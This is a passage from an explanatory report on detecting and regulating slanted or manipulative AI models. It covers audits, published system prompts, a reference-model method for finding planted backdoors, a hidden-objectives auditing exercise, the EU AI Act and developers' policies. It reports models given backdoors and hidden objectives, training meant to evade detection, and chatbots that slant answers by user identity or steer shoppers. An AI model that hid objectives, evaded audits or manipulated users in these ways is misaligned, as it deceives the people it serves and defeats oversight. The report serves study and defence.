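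The abortion results show unequal treatment, but they don't show distortion because the question has no agreed answer. Climate change is a better test. On that topic and on Nazism, five of the six systems kept the same position whoever was asking, while Grok accommodated climate sceptics the most. No real users took part, so the study doesn't show how these answers would affect people's beliefs.

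Audits also go out of date. Grok 3 and Grok 4.3 both accommodated conservative users on abortion, but only Grok 3 accommodated liberal users. A test that used one standard user could easily have missed the change.

Even a thorough audit usually can't identify the cause of a slant. The cause could be the training, the system prompt, or a separate filter that blocks questions or edits answers, and Timoneda notes that developers disclose only part of this process. An audit can also miss a slant that affects only a few people or situations. Lamerton and Roger found that outside testing can fail to detect loyalties with a sufficiently narrow target.

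### Published system prompts

Publishing a system prompt lets outsiders look for slanted instructions. If xAI had been publishing Grok's prompt in May 2025, anyone reading it could have found the instruction behind the "white genocide" replies. Outsiders can also compare successive versions of a prompt and ask who made a change and why. If the developer offers direct access to the model, outsiders can test it with and without a suspicious instruction.

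A published prompt doesn't show a slant that comes from training or from the choice of sources, and it would not have exposed Grok 4's searches for Elon Musk's opinions. Readers also have to trust that the company is using the prompt it published. And a developer's prompt covers only the developer's own product, so a pharmacy's customers couldn't use it to learn what instructions the pharmacy had added to its assistant.

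Some slanted instructions look innocent, too, such as the supplement seller's rule against discussing drug interactions. But investigators would know from the prompt which answers to test.

### Comparing a model with a reference model

Someone with access to a model's internals doesn't have to wait for a slant to appear in an answer. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, developed a way to search for hidden behaviour without knowing what it is. It has four steps:

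1. The auditor takes the suspect model and a publicly available model that is assumed to be clean.
2. The auditor trains the clean model to reproduce the suspect's activations on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. The result is a reference model.
3. Both models then process a different, wider set of prompts.
4. The auditor ranks these prompts by how much the two models' activations differ and investigates the ones at the top.

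The reference model learns how the suspect model handles ordinary requests. If the suspect model has a hidden behaviour that these requests rarely trigger, the reference model has little chance to learn it, so the two models respond differently when a prompt comes close to the trigger.

Haselhorst and colleagues tried the method on eight models with planted backdoors, which are behaviours that appear only under particular conditions. One model gave politically slanted answers only to users who claimed a link to the federal government and asked about policy. When the researchers used prompts that triggered the behaviours, the method flagged all eight models. The lowest of the eight scores was 7.0, and a score above 1.645 would place a group of prompts in roughly the top 5%.

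A real auditor wouldn't know the triggers, so the researchers also ranked 518 groups of prompts that a language model had written without knowing about any backdoor. They scored each ranking by how close the relevant groups came to the top, with 1 for a perfect ranking. The rankings for the eight models scored between 0.40 and 0.85, compared with 0.16 to 0.31 for a random order. This gives an auditor a much better place to start, but the top 5% of the list is still about 26 groups, most of which may have nothing to do with a hidden behaviour.

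### What the comparison misses

The results were weaker for political censorship in two Chinese models, a case closer to the slants that real users meet. Prompts on politically sensitive Chinese topics stood out clearly in Qwen2.5, with a score of 5.0. In a DeepSeek model, they scored 0.85 on the same measure, well below the cut-off, and 1.76 on an alternative measure, just above it. None of the relevant groups reached DeepSeek's top ten on either measure.

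The method also can't find a slant that appears in ordinary conversations. If a model always plays down side effects, and the ordinary prompts include health questions, the reference model learns to play them down too, and the two models no longer differ. An outside tester has a better chance of catching the slant, because any fair comparison of the model's answers with the evidence would reveal it.

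Haselhorst and colleagues tested only fairly small models, with 7 to 9 billion weights. They also warn that a difference produced by post-training doesn't show that anyone intended it. In one of their backdoored models, training designed to evade detection also made the backdoor much less reliable, but they haven't tested whether this happens in other models.

### The 2025 auditing exercise

In a 2025 exercise by Marks and colleagues, some teams trained models to have hidden objectives, and other teams, with different levels of access, tried to find them. According to Lamerton and Roger's summary, auditors could recover hidden objectives with tools that break a model's activations down into recognisable features, but asking the model directly never worked under realistic conditions.

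Researchers with access to a model's internals can also find a position that its advice doesn't show, as Pradhan and colleagues did by using probes on Ministral. But outsiders can do this only with models whose weights are public. For ChatGPT or Claude, they would need help from the developer, which may be the company they suspect.

### What EU law prohibits

The European Union's AI Act bans some forms of manipulation. Article 5(1)(a), in the July 2026 text published by the law firm Osborne Clarke (2026), applies only if four conditions are all met:

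1. Someone puts an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system uses subliminal, "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques".
3. The techniques are meant to distort people's behaviour materially, or have that effect. They must noticeably impair people's ability to make an informed decision and lead them to one they would not otherwise have made.
4. The decision causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

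Amendments adopted in July 2026 left this clause unchanged and added two bans on AI-generated sexual imagery. Authorities were due to begin enforcing the Article 5 bans on 2 August, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026).

The European Commission's guidelines interpret "purposefully" more broadly than the word suggests. As the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains, the ban can apply even if neither the developer nor the deployer meant to manipulate anyone. It doesn't apply if the effect is incidental and the company took suitable precautions. A supplement seller who noticed a convenient bias and left it in place would have trouble using that defence.

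The guidelines cover physical, psychological and financial harm. The relevant factors are how severe the harm is, how many people it affects, how vulnerable they are and whether it can be reversed, but the effect on each individual must still be significant. The ban does not cover an AI system that appeals to emotion while remaining transparent and accurate, or one that makes accidental factual errors, if the company has warned users that this can happen.

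### What a test of significant harm would miss

Article 5 targets harmful decisions, so it would probably miss several of the methods that worked in experiments.

| Method | What happened in the experiment | Why the ban would probably miss it |
|---|---|---|
| Politically framed history summaries | Opinions ended up about 8 points apart on a scale from 0 to 100 | Readers changed their opinions but made no harmful decision |
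| Slanted writing suggestions | Support for standardised tests rose by about 12 points on the same scale | The same reason |
| Chatbot that promotes sponsored books | 61% of shoppers chose a sponsored book | A shopper loses little by choosing the wrong e-book |
| Chatbot that takes the user's side | Users felt more "in the right" and less willing to make amends | Harm to a relationship is hard to prove and to trace to the chatbot |

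The ban also deals poorly with small harms to many people. If the worst result for each of the 200,000 extra supplement buyers in the earlier example is a groggy morning, the harm may never count as significant. But the ban could apply if the chatbot hid a dangerous drug interaction or persuaded someone to stop taking essential medication.

Akbulut and colleagues don't limit their tests to significant harm, partly because small harms to individuals can add up to large harm to society. They also argue that manipulation wrongs people by undermining their reasoning, even if it fails to change their minds.

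Other laws may fill some of the gaps. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, regulators enforcing the EU's rules on unfair commercial practices have to show only that a practice is likely to influence an average consumer's purchase. In a case against a supplement seller, that would be easier to prove than significant harm, but it would not help with a chatbot that shifts political opinions and sells nothing.

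The AI Act also requires chatbots to tell users that they are talking to an AI. This would help against covert campaigns like the one on Reddit, but less against the other methods, because participants in the conspiracy experiments knew they were talking to an AI and still came to believe false claims.

### The EU code of practice

A voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI covers more than Article 5 does. If they follow the code, developers of the most advanced models must always assess four risks, including harmful manipulation, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The code's definition of harmful manipulation begins with "the strategic distortion of human behaviour" or beliefs, so a change of belief can count even if no harmful decision follows.

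How developers should assess this risk is less clear. The European Partnership for Democracy (2025) criticised the language as too abstract and asked for it to name specific threats, such as personalised messages that discourage people from voting. A taskforce of companies that signed the code has since discussed how to identify scenarios for harmful manipulation, according to CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation*.

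The code's safety chapter applies only to models advanced enough to pose "systemic" risks, but less advanced models can also manipulate people, as Hackenburg and colleagues found in experiments with a small Llama model. A company that slanted such a model might have no duties under the safety chapter, although Article 5 would still apply.

### What developers forbid and test

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each have policies or tests that address some of these methods. The policies differ in scope, and the tests measure different things.

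| Developer | What it forbids or promises | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Not to use system messages to intentionally compromise objectivity in its own products; to keep advertisers from shaping answers | Political bias in answers to prompts with different slants |
| Anthropic | Tells Claude not to favour Anthropic's interests when helping users | Whether a model argues opposing political positions equally well |
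| Google DeepMind | Sets an alert threshold for a model's ability to manipulate | How often a model uses manipulative tactics, and how much it changes people's beliefs and behaviour |

In July 2026, OpenAI also published an account of how its safety work fits the EU code (Daws, 2026, *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code*).

Google DeepMind's test is the only one in the table that measures changes in real people's beliefs, but its comparison with one-sided cards doesn't measure distortion. OpenAI's and Anthropic's political tests use single exchanges and don't vary the user's identity, so they could miss a slant that develops over a conversation or depends on who is asking.

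Testing a model before release can't cover what deployers add later, such as a one-sided database, so someone also has to test the finished product.
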